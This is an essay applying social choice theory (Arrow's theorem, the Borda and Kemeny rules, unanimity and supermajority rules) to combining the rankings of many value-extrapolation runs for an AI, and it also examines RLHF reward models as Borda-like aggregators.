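With thousands of runs, a few odd endpoints can easily violate value restriction by putting options in the places they never occupy in the other rankings, but this does not mean the majority preferences will form a circle. If 2,990 of 3,001 runs share one ranking, the majorities follow it, whatever the other 11 contain. An AI therefore does not need every run to meet an exact condition, and how most of the runs are distributed matters more.

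### Restrictions that do not help

Some restrictions do not avoid Arrow's impossibility result, as Okasha proved for the limits on probabilities in Bayesian inference. His proof converts arbitrary scores into permissible ones in two steps. The first applies a function that preserves order and puts every number between 0 and 1, turning −3, 0 and 8 into 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, for example. The second divides the scores for prior probability by their sum, here 1.6, which gives 0.125, 0.3125 and 0.5625. These add up to 1, as he requires of prior probabilities, and keep the original order. An acceptable rule that used only the order of the probabilities could therefore be turned into an acceptable rule for all profiles, which Arrow's theorem rules out.

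The probabilities are bounded, but they can still represent any ranking. Likewise, scoring futures from 0 to 100 in every run would not help a rule that uses only their order.

A restriction can also fail to help if it applies only to some lists of futures. Adler requires that when advisors rank two lists of the same length in the same pattern, the combined rankings must also have the same pattern. Otherwise, something other than the advisors' preferences would be influencing the result. Suppose one list of three futures always produces single-peaked profiles, while another can produce any profile. Arrow's theorem rules out an acceptable rule for the second list, and Adler's requirement prevents the first list from having its own rule. Adler does not require complete rankings, so a rule remains in his version, but it is a very cautious one that leaves two options unranked whenever advisors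 have opposite preferences about them. Following the majorities, and using the Borda count when they form a cycle, would satisfy Adler's requirement but violate independence on the second list.

### More than one dimension

Futures that differ in one important respect can be placed along a line. Suppose instead that they differ in two: the resources available to each person and the amount of land left wild, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Each run ranks one combination highest and ranks other futures lower the further they are from it in a straight line. Run 1's highest-ranked combination is 2 for resources and 2 for wild land, which leaves room for many people. Run 2's is 8 and 2, and run 3's is 2 and 8.

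| Future | Resources per person | Wild land | Distance from run 1's favourite | Distance from run 2's favourite | Distance from run 3's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| D | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Among A, B and C, run 1 has the ranking A, B, C, run 2 has B, C, A, and run 3 has C, A, B. The majority preference is circular again, although the preferences are single-peaked along each scale when the other is fixed. Taking the median on each scale separately does not solve the problem, because it gives 2 and 2, which is future A, and runs 2 and 3 both rank C above A.

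An AI that followed majorities here could move from C to B, then to A, then to D, because at each step two of the three runs rank the new option higher. It would end up at D, which all three runs rank below C, where it started.

Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of voters, a point that no other point beats in a majority vote generally exists only if it is some voter's favourite and the other favourites balance in pairs on opposite sides of it. Three runs with preferences like those in the table therefore have such a point only if their favourites lie on one straight line. A small shift in one favourite usually upsets the balance. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when preferences depend on distance in this way and no such point exists, a chain of majority preferences leads from any point to any other.

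These results assume that every combination on the scales is available. An AI that compares a short list of futures may not encounter a cycle, and if nearly all the runs have similar favourites, any cycles may involve only small differences between good futures. But possible futures differ in far more than two respects, and Yudkowsky thinks human motivation has hundreds of components. The rankings would be single-peaked across all these differences only if reflection settled almost every question and left the runs disagreeing about just one.

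### Morreau's argument about fixed rankings

Morreau argues that unrestricted domain can fail even if the rankings have no common line. He considers how scientists compare theories by criteria such as simplicity and accuracy. If one statistical model has fewer adjustable parameters than another, it could not have had more, because it would then have been a different model. Simplicity is therefore "rigid", meaning that it can rank a given set of theories in only one way. Accuracy is not rigid, because the data might have turned out differently. Unrestricted domain requires a rule to accept profiles in which simplicity ranks the same theories in another order, but Morreau argues that such profiles cannot arise.

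In his 2015 reply, Okasha first considers whether simplicity is rigid. The philosopher David Hull held that "Darwinian theory" refers to a historical lineage of ideas that need not share any essential content. If so, a theory could change a great deal, perhaps enough to alter its simplicity, and remain the same theory. Okasha still leans toward Morreau's view. He also declines to treat T₁ and T₂ as labels that could stand for different theories in different profiles, because Arrow's framework keeps the options fixed. He therefore admits that he was wrong to call unrestricted domain unobjectionable for theory choice.

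But he denies that this removes the threat, because Arrow's condition is stronger than the theorem needs. Economists have found many smaller domains on which the other conditions still conflict. To show that theory choice is safe, Morreau would have to find a rule that meets those conditions on the domain that rigidity leaves. Morreau (2013) grants in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* that related theorems constrain theory choice to some extent, because they require only a domain that is "rich" in a technical sense.

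Okasha reduces the question to a case with two criteria, in which simplicity has one fixed ranking and accuracy may have any. He did not know whether Arrow's other conditions were compatible in this case, but John Weymark gave him a partial answer, that they are compatible when rankings have no ties. For example, if simplicity always ranks three theories T₁, T₂, T₃, a rule can always put T₁ first and rank T₂ and T₃ by accuracy. Neither criterion is a dictator, because accuracy can place T₃ above T₂ despite simplicity's ranking, and T₁ stays first even when accuracy ranks it lower.

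This is a poor way to do science, since the simplest theory is chosen however badly it fits the data. Weymark showed that every acceptable rule for this case has a similar fault, because among any three theories, a single criterion always determines the ranking of at least one pair. So although Morreau is right that Arrow's theorem does not apply to this example, the rules that remain possible are not much better than a dictatorship. His argument also does not affect Okasha's Bayesian example, because neither prior probabilities nor likelihoods are rigid.

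### Could a run have ended differently?

A similar argument applies within a run, where the person weighs values such as total welfare and wild nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Susan Hurley made this argument about moral values in the 1980s. Unlike a person's preferences, a moral criterion's ranking of given options cannot change. If all the facts about futures A, B and C are fixed, so is their order by total welfare. Arrow's theorem may therefore threaten the person's own weighing of values less than it threatens the combination of endpoint rankings.

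Each run of value extrapolation has a particular starting person and path of reflection. If the program is deterministic once these are fixed, repeating run 1 exactly will always give the same endpoint ranking, even though reflection might end elsewhere for a different person or along a different path. We may not know the ranking beforehand, but like the truth or falsity of Goldbach's conjecture, it could not have been otherwise. Only one profile is then possible for 3,000 fully specified runs. Arrow's independence condition compares different profiles, so any aggregation rule satisfies it trivially when only one is possible.

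Greaves and Lederman consider a similar move for the problem of aggregating people's idealized preferences between living different lives. Someone might say that each possible world has its own rule, which needs to handle only the profile that occurs in that world. They reply that this affords "only a superficial appearance of a solution". The way the correct result depends on the profile across all these worlds is itself an aggregation rule, which must handle many profiles.

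The same reply applies to runs. The programmers could use the program for another starting person or choose other paths, and they need to explain how its result would depend on the endpoints. Okasha reports a related argument by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that anyone who justifies a choice by people's actual preferences must consider what the choice would have been if those preferences had been different. If the programmers cannot say what the AI would have done had most runs ranked C first, they have not explained how its choice of B depends on the runs.

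Even if the programmers consider only the actual profile, a version of the problem remains. In 1976, Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved impossibility theorems for a single profile. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires the combined ranking to order A and B the same way as C and D whenever every run does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes neutrality as easy to reject for social decisions, because facts other than people's preferences may matter, such as who is rich and who is poor. Programmers who want the AI's ranking to come only from extrapolated values can reject it less easily. If the runs divide in the same way over two pairs of futures and the AI treats the pairs differently, the difference must come from something the programmers put into the rule.

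In the circle, neutrality constrains the ranking more if we add anonymity, which means that only the number of runs on each side matters. Two runs prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the AI must treat the three comparisons alike. Ranking the first future above the second in all three would create a cycle, and so would ranking it below the second in all three. The only ranking left is a three-way tie, so the AI has to choose among A, B and C on some other basis.

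## The view that independence of irrelevant alternatives should be dropped

Under Arrow's independence condition, the combined order of A and B depends only on how the runs order A and B. Adding scores and excluding profiles both avoid the impossibility while keeping some version of this condition. Some theorists would rather drop it, because it excludes evidence about strength of preference. A run that ranks A first, B last and dozens of other futures in between probably favors A over B more strongly than a run that ranks A just above B. Independence requires the rule to treat these two runs alike when it orders A and B.

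### What a third future can reveal

The Borda count uses this evidence. In each run, a future earns one point for every future ranked below it, so with three futures, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place none. Suppose three runs end in the ranking A, B, C and two end in B, C, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs with A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two runs with B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
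| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The combined ranking is B, A, C. If the last two runs had ended in B, A, C instead, the totals would be 8 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C, and A would come first. The order of A and B within each run would be unchanged, so the reversal violates independence.

The reversal makes sense if positions in a ranking indicate strength of preference. In the first profile, two runs place C between B and A, which suggests a strong preference for B over A. In the second profile, no option falls between B and A, so there is less reason to let two runs outweigh three.

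In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Maskin (2025) makes this inference precise. Suppose an observer knows how a run ranks three futures but not the scores behind the ranking. The observer has no advance reason to treat the futures differently, so every assignment of scores to them is equally likely. Say the scores are 10, 6 and 0. If C lies between A and B, the gap between A and B is 10. If C is last, the gap is 4, and if C is first, it is 6, which gives an average of 5. The expected gap is therefore twice as large when C lies between them, and the same holds for any three unequal scores. The Borda count uses this ratio, because a lead of two places is worth two points and a lead of one place is worth one. With more than three futures, the exact ratios depend on how the scores are spread.

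The inference relies on ignorance about the futures. Maskin justifies this ignorance by assuming that a society adopts its rule before it knows what the options will be. Programmers who write a rule before the runs are in the same position. But the AI that applies the rule can see the futures. If C is a copy of A with one extra tree, we learn almost nothing about the distance from B to A when C is ranked between them.

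The argument also concerns gaps within a single run, but the Borda count adds points across runs, so a two-place lead in one run has to cancel one-place leads in two others. Maskin acknowledges that this in effect compares voters, although he doesn't state such a comparison in any of his conditions.

### A weaker independence condition

Maskin does not want to abandon independence altogether, because it protects elections from spoilers. He gives an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries in the United States:

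- 40 per cent of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third.
- 35 per cent rank Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third.
- 25 per cent rank Rubio first, Kasich second and Trump third.

Under plurality rule, which counts only first places, Trump wins with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters had ranked the candidates Kasich, Trump, Rubio, Kasich would have won with 60 per cent. Plurality rule therefore violates independence, because the result between Kasich and Trump would have changed even though no voter's preference between them had.

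Maskin's weaker condition also forbids this reversal. It requires the combined order of two options to stay the same if every voter keeps both their order and the number of other options between them. Rubio is never between Trump and Kasich, so their combined order must stay the same. In the Borda example, C moves out from between B and A, so the condition allows their combined order to change.

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with unrestricted domain, anonymity and four others:

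- **Neutrality:** if we swap the labels of the options in every ranking, the result changes only by the same swap. This is weaker than the neutrality in the single-profile theorems.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if A rises relative to B in some runs, it cannot fall relative to B in the combined ranking, and if the two were level, A moves ahead.
- **Ranking consistency:** if we divide the runs into groups and the rule gives every group the same ranking, without ties, then the top option in that ranking also comes first for all the runs together.
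- **Continuity:** a clear lead survives a sufficiently small change in the shares of runs with each ranking.

Weak Pareto and the ban on dictators then follow automatically.

The proof's main idea is easiest to see when every run ends in one of the circle's three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. If each accounts for a third of the runs, anonymity and neutrality force a tie. The rankings A, B, C and C, A, B both put A directly above B, while B, C, A puts C between B and A. Under Maskin's condition, the order of A and B can therefore depend only on the share of runs that end in B, C, A. Since A and B tie when that share is one third, positive responsiveness puts A ahead when it is smaller and B ahead when it is larger. The Borda count gives the same result, because each B, C, A run gives B a two-point lead over A and every other run gives A a one-point lead over B.

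When only these three rankings can occur, the Borda count satisfies even Arrow's independence condition, because a run's order of A and B determines whether C lies between them. It therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, even though pairwise majority can still produce cycles from these rankings.

Maskin's result depends on all of its conditions. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies other rules that satisfy the weaker independence condition. One of these rules, for three options, fails only ranking consistency. It counts one-place and two-place leads much as Borda does, but multiplies them by weights that vary between 6 and 7 depending on the profile, so it can differ from the Borda count only in close contests.

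Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters, whereas any machine carries out a finite number of runs. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finitely many voters. It replaces continuity with a condition that keeps the rule from being overly sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken independence in a different way from Maskin. Their condition, combined with five others that known voting procedures widely satisfy, singles out a method other than the Borda count. Maskin's theorem therefore supports the Borda count mainly for people who accept his reason for weakening independence, which is that positions in a ranking reveal strength of preference.

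### Kemeny's rule as a rival

The Kemeny rule, which minimizes pairwise disagreements with the runs, also violates independence, but it does not depend on how many futures a run places between two others. In the example with five runs, it returns A, B, C for both profiles. Three of the five runs rank A first, so A beats each of the other futures by a majority, but the Borda count puts B first in the first profile. Anyone who thinks a future that most runs rank first should come first will see this as a serious fault in the Borda count.

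The Kemeny rule violates even Maskin's weaker condition. It orders Grossi's 60 rankings B, C, A. If the ten runs that ranked C, A, B had ranked A, B, C instead, C would still not be between A and B in those runs, but the Kemeny rule would return A, B, C, reversing the order of A and B. The Borda count gives B an 11-point lead over A in both cases.

Which rule uses the evidence better depends partly on the kind of errors the runs make. In the model that supports the Kemeny rule, a run is equally likely to judge any pair correctly. If runs more often misjudge futures that are close in value, a lead of several places is better evidence than a lead of one, and a good rule should take positions into account.

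### Borda counts for moral theories

William MacAskill proposed in 2016 that someone unsure which moral theory is true should use a Borda count when the theories only rank the options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) develop the proposal in *Moral Uncertainty*. They treat moral theories as voters and weight each theory's points by the person's credence in it, which is the probability the person gives to its being true. One of their examples of a theory that only ranks options is Kant's ethics. It ranks murder below lying and lying below failing to help someone in need, but they doubt that it gives any meaning to the claim that one of these differences is larger than the other.

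In one case, a judge named Julia is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict him (A), call for a retrial, which makes a riot much less likely (B), or acquit him (C). Her credences are:

- 35 per cent in a form of utilitarianism that ranks the options A, B, C.
- 34 per cent in common-sense morality, which ranks them B, C, A.
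- 31 per cent in a theory based on duties, which ranks them C, B, A.

If Julia follows the theory she finds most probable, she convicts an innocent man. If she instead multiplies each theory's points by its percentage, B gets 134, C 96 and A 70, so she calls for a retrial, which every theory ranks first or second. Pairwise majority also puts B first, so the case counts against following a single favourite theory but does not favour Borda over majority methods.

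MacAskill and colleagues argue against those methods by appealing to a condition they call Updating Consistency. If a theory ranks one option above another and the combined ranking does too, then raising one's credence in that theory should not reverse the combined order. In value extrapolation, adding more runs with the same endpoint corresponds to raising one's credence in a theory. Their numerical example applies directly if we replace credences with numbers of runs.

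| Endpoint ranking | Runs at first | After four more runs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5 | 5 |
| D, A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| D, A, C, B | 3 | 3 |
| B, C, D, A | 4 | 4 |
| C, D, B, A | 1 | 5 |

The Simpson–Kramer method ranks futures by the size of their worst defeat in a majority contest, with the smallest first. At first, D wins because its worst defeat is 10 to 6, against C. After the four extra runs, D loses to C by 14 to 6, while B's worst defeat is 11 to 9, so B wins. All four extra runs rank D above B, yet adding them changes the winner from D to B. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that the same fault affects every method, including the Kemeny rule, that elects the option that beats all the others by majority whenever there is one.

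The Borda count cannot have this fault, because a run that ranks D above B always adds more points to D than to B. Avoiding the fault matters more for extrapolation than for most elections, since programmers can add runs whenever they like.

MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called Cancellation to single out Borda among the rules that award points by position. Cancellation requires all options to tie if, for every pair, the credence that the first is better equals the credence that the second is better. Suppose that half of the runs rank the options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Cancellation then requires a three-way tie, but a cautious person might choose B because no run ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people should be risk-neutral here, as they should be when they can compare the sizes of moral differences. This will not persuade someone who thinks an AI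 should take special care to avoid futures that many runs rank last.

Ties within a ranking require a further decision. MacAskill and colleagues first give each option the number of options below it minus the number above it, so that every theory's points add up to zero. Later in the book they notice that this gives less influence to rankings with many ties, and they rescale the points so that every theory's points have the same variance, a measure of spread. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories. One ranks A and B tied at the top and C and D tied below them, and the other ranks them D, C, B, A. Without rescaling, B and D share first place. The points have a variance of 4 in the first theory and 5 in the second, so rescaling stretches the first theory's points relative to the second's, and B wins alone.

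The same rescaling would give a run that ends with many ties as much influence as a run with none. This is reasonable if every path of reflection should have equal weight, but it fits poorly with the idea that points indicate strength of preference, since someone who ranks many futures equally may care little which of them happens.

### How many options are there?

The Borda count also depends on how finely someone divides the options. In the first profile of the five-run example, B leads A by 4 points to 2 if each run gives an option the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Suppose we split A into four versions that differ only in the position of one tree, and every run ranks the four level. Each version of A still gets 2 points, but B now gets 1, because three runs rank four options above it instead of one. A now beats B only because we described A in more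 detail.

MacAskill and colleagues address this by giving each option a size, which they call a measure, and adding up sizes instead of counting options. If the four versions split the size of the original A between them, the scores return to 4 for B and 2 for A. However, this works fully only if the runs rank the four versions equally. If every run has the same slight preferences among them, the version they rank highest gets 5.75 points and ranks above B.

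Using the Borda count also requires deciding which options to include. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively include only those available in the situation, although this makes the Borda count menu-dependent, meaning that removing one option can reverse the order of two others. Including every conceivable option would prevent this, but they think the scores would be very difficult or impossible to work out.

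The philosopher Christian Tarsney raised two objections in 2019. One is that the Borda count seems to treat theories that only rank options as if they also measured the differences between them, since a two-place lead counts twice as much as a one-place lead. The 2020 book denies this, saying that the points are only a way of reaching a decision and do not represent how much better one option is according to the theory. But anyone who gives that answer cannot also rely on Maskin's argument, which assumes that positions indicate real differences in strength.

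Tarsney also objects that there may be no natural measure on options, in which case the Borda count could depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. He prefers the uncovered set, which compares options in pairs and eliminates only those that lose in an especially strong sense. Where majorities form a circle among three options, it eliminates none of them, so it would not determine an AI's choice between A, B and C.

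Replacing theories with runs weakens the first objection. The person in run 1 may well prefer A to B much more strongly than B to C, even if the program records only the ranking, and the points then estimate something real. But a program that can get a ranking from the person can usually also get an estimate of how strong the preferences are, and even a rough estimate may be better evidence than positions in the ranking. The Borda count is more useful if the person can't give an estimate, or if estimates from different runs aren't comparable, although in that case adding up points needs a justification other than Maskin's.

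The second objection becomes stronger when the options are futures of the whole world. Julia has three recognizable options, but a future has no obvious boundaries, so a program could list a million versions of one future and only one version of another. Whoever writes the list, or defines the measure that corrects it, can influence which future wins without changing anyone's values.

### Reward models that count like Borda

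Developers of language models already aggregate conflicting judgments in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of y minus the score of z. It treats disagreement as random noise around a single set of scores.

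Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out a theorem on which the fitted scores rank responses exactly as the Borda count does, given four conditions:

- The developers know what share of the annotators prefers each response in every pair, as they would with unlimited data.
- They draw both responses in a comparison independently from the same distribution.
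- The reward model can give each response any score, whatever scores it gives to others.
- The best-fitting scores are finite.

The proof uses a response's win rate, the probability that an annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn response. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each response equals the actual one, since otherwise raising or lowering the response's score would improve the fit. A response's predicted win rate rises with its score, so responses with higher actual win rates have higher scores. Ranking by win rate is the same as ranking by Borda points if all responses are equally likely to be drawn.

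We can treat the five runs in the first Borda example as annotators who compare every pair. A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2, and these win counts are also their Borda points. If we set A's score to 0, the best fit gives about 0.31 to B and −1.24 to C. The model predicts that B will beat A about 58 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent of the annotators prefer B to A.

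The result depends on how developers prepare the data. Some replace the annotators' individual answers for each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues explain that the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins both its contests and replaces B in first place.

Near-duplicates cause the same trouble here as in the Borda count for moral theories. A language model can word one answer in many slightly different ways, and the number of versions in the data may influence the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy, proposed by Procaccia and others in 2025, that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it. Like MacAskill's measure, this requires someone to decide when two responses count as close.

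Pairwise comparisons also give little information about strength of preference. Halpern and colleagues report a 2025 result by Gölz and others about annotators who choose their preferred response more reliably the more strongly they prefer it. In the worst case, the best response's average value to the annotators exceeds the Borda winner's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the annotators' overall reliability. Greater reliability widens this worst-case gap because when annotators nearly always pick the response they prefer, their choices show which one they prefer but not by how much.

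Actual reward models do not meet the condition that every response can have any score, because they calculate scores from features of the responses, using the same parameters for all of them. They do this so that they can score responses nobody has compared. The resulting rankings can violate even weak Pareto, which the Borda count always satisfies. Ge and others proved this in 2024 for linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features.

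Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a case that needs only one voter. Each response has two features, and the voter scores it by adding half the first feature to the second. The three responses below follow their construction.

| Response | Features | Voter's score | Approximate fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
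| B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

In this case, the squares of the reward model's weights must add up to 1. The best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that increases A's large lead over B and C. It therefore ranks B above C, although the only voter prefers C. With several voters, disagreement can limit the weights in a similar way even without this constraint.

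Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. A response can then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward. More flexible reward models can fail in the same way, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy recover weak Pareto under suitable assumptions if the comparisons cover all directions of difference between responses evenly and the differences are equally large. Even then, the reward model may contradict the majority preferences when these form a ranking.

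Developers can also build the conditions into the fitting procedure. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) adds a correction to each response's linear score, and looks for the smallest total correction that respects every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible, given that majority preferences can form circles. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so the model has to score new responses with the linear formula alone, which may still violate both conditions. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes the linear formula for each comparison it gets wrong. In the paper's experiments, this version produced fewer violations than the linear Bradley–Terry model.

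An extrapolating AI could avoid these failures of weak Pareto by computing the Borda count from the endpoint rankings, if the list of futures is short enough for every run to rank in full. If the list is too long, the AI would have to learn a scoring function from a sample of comparisons. It might then give up independence and still rank B above A even if every run ranks A above B.

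## The view that a complete ranking is not needed: partial rankings and random choice

The Borda and Kemeny rules always return a complete ranking, but they violate independence. Another option is to keep independence and require less of the output. The AI might rank two futures only where the runs agree, pick a best future without ranking the rest, or draw one run at random and follow it.

### Coherence in Yudkowsky's proposal

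Yudkowsky never intended coherent extrapolated volition to settle every question. In a comment on the name, he explains that "coherent" means the AI should "only act on the coherent parts", not that a person's extrapolated values must be coherent. Where reflection could reach several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself".

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong disagreement from others. Coherence increases when more people agree and when their support is stronger or more settled. It differs from majority voting because a strong and consistent preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

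Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He considers this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

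This account relies on the strength of people's wishes. If the runs supply only rankings, the AI has to judge agreement by which runs rank which future higher. A theorem of Adler's shows that under Arrow-like conditions, a single dissenting run is enough to prevent a verdict.

### The Unanimity Rule

Without completeness, the combined ranking in Adler's theorem may be partial, leaving some pairs of futures unranked. Being unranked is different from being level. To see this, take the three runs from the circle and add a future D, which is the same as C except that a preventable disease kills some of the animals. Every run ranks D directly below C:

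| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Run 1 | A, B, C, D |
| Run 2 | B, C, D, A |
| Run 3 | C, D, A, B |

If A were tied with both C and D, transitivity would make C and D tied with each other, even though every run ranks C above D. Leaving A unranked against both avoids this problem.

The Unanimity Rule places one future at least as high as another if and only if every run does. Here it ranks C above D and leaves the other five pairs unranked. Adler proves that this is the only rule that always gives a transitive ranking, complete or partial, and meets weak Pareto, anonymity, independence and a further condition, intermediate Pareto. Adler assumes that there are at least three options and that every profile is possible.

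Intermediate Pareto requires that if every run ranks x at least as high as y, the combined ranking does too. This includes cases where some runs rank x above y and the rest rank them level. Adler thinks the combined ranking should not rank y higher or leave the pair unranked in these cases, because no run does either. He accepts that some readers may see even this as a disagreement that leaves the pair unranked. They could instead require only that futures be level when every run ranks them level. This weaker requirement allows some other rules, but all of them still leave a pair unranked when two runs rank it in opposite orders.

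The theorem builds on a result John Weymark published in 1984, and its proof begins like that of Arrow's theorem. A group of runs is decisive if the combined ranking places one option above another whenever every run in the group does. The argument that a group decisive over one pair is decisive over all pairs doesn't use completeness, so it still works. The next step in Arrow's proof splits a decisive group in two and shows that one part is decisive, but it relies on completeness by assuming that the combined ranking places A above B, below B or level with B. If the combined ranking can leave A and B unranked, the splitting may stop before it reaches a single run.

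Suppose a decisive group contains no smaller decisive group. Then every member has a veto. Say the group consists of runs 1, 2 and 3, and suppose run 1 has no veto, so that it ranks A above B in some case where the combined ranking places B at least as high as A. By independence, we can move C without affecting the combined order of A and B. We put C between A and B in run 1, below both in runs 2 and 3, and at the top in all runs outside the group. All three members rank A above C, so the combined ranking does too, and since it places B at least as high as A, it also places B above C. But only runs 2 and 3 rank B above C. Since the combined ranking matches theirs against all the others, the spreading argument makes them decisive by themselves, which contradicts the assumption that there is no smaller decisive group.

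Anonymity then requires the group to include all the runs. If it left one out, we could swap a member for the excluded run and get a second decisive group. Suppose that everyone in the second group ranks x above y, while the member we removed ranks y above x. The second group would force x above y, but the removed member's veto would prevent that ranking. So every run has a veto over every pair, and the two Pareto conditions determine the ranking where no run vetoes it.

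Michael Smith held that there are moral facts only if fully rational people would converge. Adler reaches a similar requirement. If idealized people can disagree in every possible way, his conditions imply that one option is better than another only if nobody ranks them the other way round.

### Spinelessness and oligarchy

Greaves and Lederman call a rule spineless if every individual has a veto over every pair. They want to compare how well off different people are, and they take it as obvious that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. Under the Unanimity Rule, one rational and fully informed person who thinks education makes a life worse can prevent a life with more education from counting as better than an otherwise similar life with less. They expect any medium-sized country to include dissenters about almost every pair of lives, so hardly any two lives would be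 comparable.

When applied to runs, the rule has the strange effect of ranking fewer pairs as the evidence grows. Suppose each run independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking D above C. The probability that all the runs agree on C is about 90 per cent with 100 runs, 37 per cent with 1,000 and 5 per cent with 3,000. With more runs, the AI would therefore be more likely to leave the pair unranked, even as the programmers became surer that almost all reflection favours C.

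One advantage of ignoring numbers in this way is that simulating one person 1,000 times and another once gives the first person no extra weight. The only exception is that the extra runs may reach endpoints the first run missed, which can block a verdict but not reverse it.

Greaves and Lederman's Spinelessness Theorem shows that the problem does not depend on Adler's exact conditions. They assume weak Pareto, independence and a suitable form of anonymity, and they require "better than" to be transitive but allow "level with" not to be. They also assume that individuals could rank any four options in some set in any combination of orders, which is weaker than allowing every profile. Every individual then has a veto over every pair in that set. Some disagreements may still be impossible. If no idealized person could rank torturing 100,000 babies above torturing none, nobody could use a veto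 there. The vetoes matter for questions that reflection does not settle, and those questions are why aggregation was needed.

Weymark's theorem is related to Gibbard's result about oligarchies, which keeps completeness but allows "level with" to be intransitive. Gibbard called these groups "liberum veto oligarchies", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a name that recalls the right of any single deputy to block the old Polish parliament. A veto can leave two options level in Gibbard's framework and unranked in Weymark's. A dictator is an oligarchy with one member, which anonymity rules out by giving every run the same veto.

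Greaves and Lederman also consider requiring only that "better than" never forms a circle. On any finite list, that still guarantees at least one option that no other option beats. A supermajority rule can meet this requirement. Suppose the AI ranks one of three futures above another only if more than two-thirds of the runs do. A circle would need three such rankings, each absent from fewer than a third of the runs. At least one run would then contain all three, which is impossible because no run's ranking is circular.

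This is closer to what Yudkowsky meant by coherence, since it allows some dissent, but it gives up transitivity. Suppose that 40 of 100 runs rank the futures A, B, C, 30 rank them B, C, A, and 30 rank them C, A, B. Seventy runs rank A above B and 70 rank B above C, so both verdicts pass. But 40 rank A above C and 60 rank C above A, and neither is enough, so that pair stays unranked. A is then the only future that no other future beats, even though most runs rank C above it.

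The threshold also has to rise with the number of futures. With m futures, the AI can be sure of avoiding circles only if it requires more than (m − 1)/m of the runs to agree. With 3,000 runs, at least 2,001 must agree if there are three futures, at least 2,971 if there are 100, and all 3,000 if there are 3,000 or more.

Greaves and Lederman find it strange that "better than" could contain no cycles without being transitive. They add that impossibility theorems apply again if the rule must also be neutral between options. In their problem, they see a reason to reject neutrality, because Annie's preferences may deserve special weight when the question is which of two lives is better for Annie. Runs that all start from one person have no comparable connection to particular futures, so the programmers would find neutrality harder to reject.

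### Acting on a partial ranking

Greaves and Lederman point out that a theory of well-being can accept gaps in its ranking, whereas policy makers need a plan for every contingency. An AI is in the same position as policy makers, because some outcome will follow even if it leaves a pair of futures unranked.

The AI could wait, as Yudkowsky recommends. This makes sense while waiting does little harm and people may yet settle the question themselves. But waiting also leads to some future, which the runs may rank differently. If the AI acts only when every run ranks an alternative above waiting, it gives the status quo an advantage that did not come from the runs. A single run that ranks leaving nature alone above curing a disease could then prevent the cure, even though the other 2,999 runs rank the cure first.

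The AI could instead treat a future as acceptable if no other future ranks above it. In the example with D, this excludes D and allows A, B and C. But the AI could still end up with D by moving in steps. Suppose it is working towards C, switches to A, and later switches from A to D. Each switch is permissible because neither future ranks above the other, yet the AI has exchanged C for a future that every run ranks lower. It can avoid this by remembering which futures it has given up and never accepting one that ranks below any of them.

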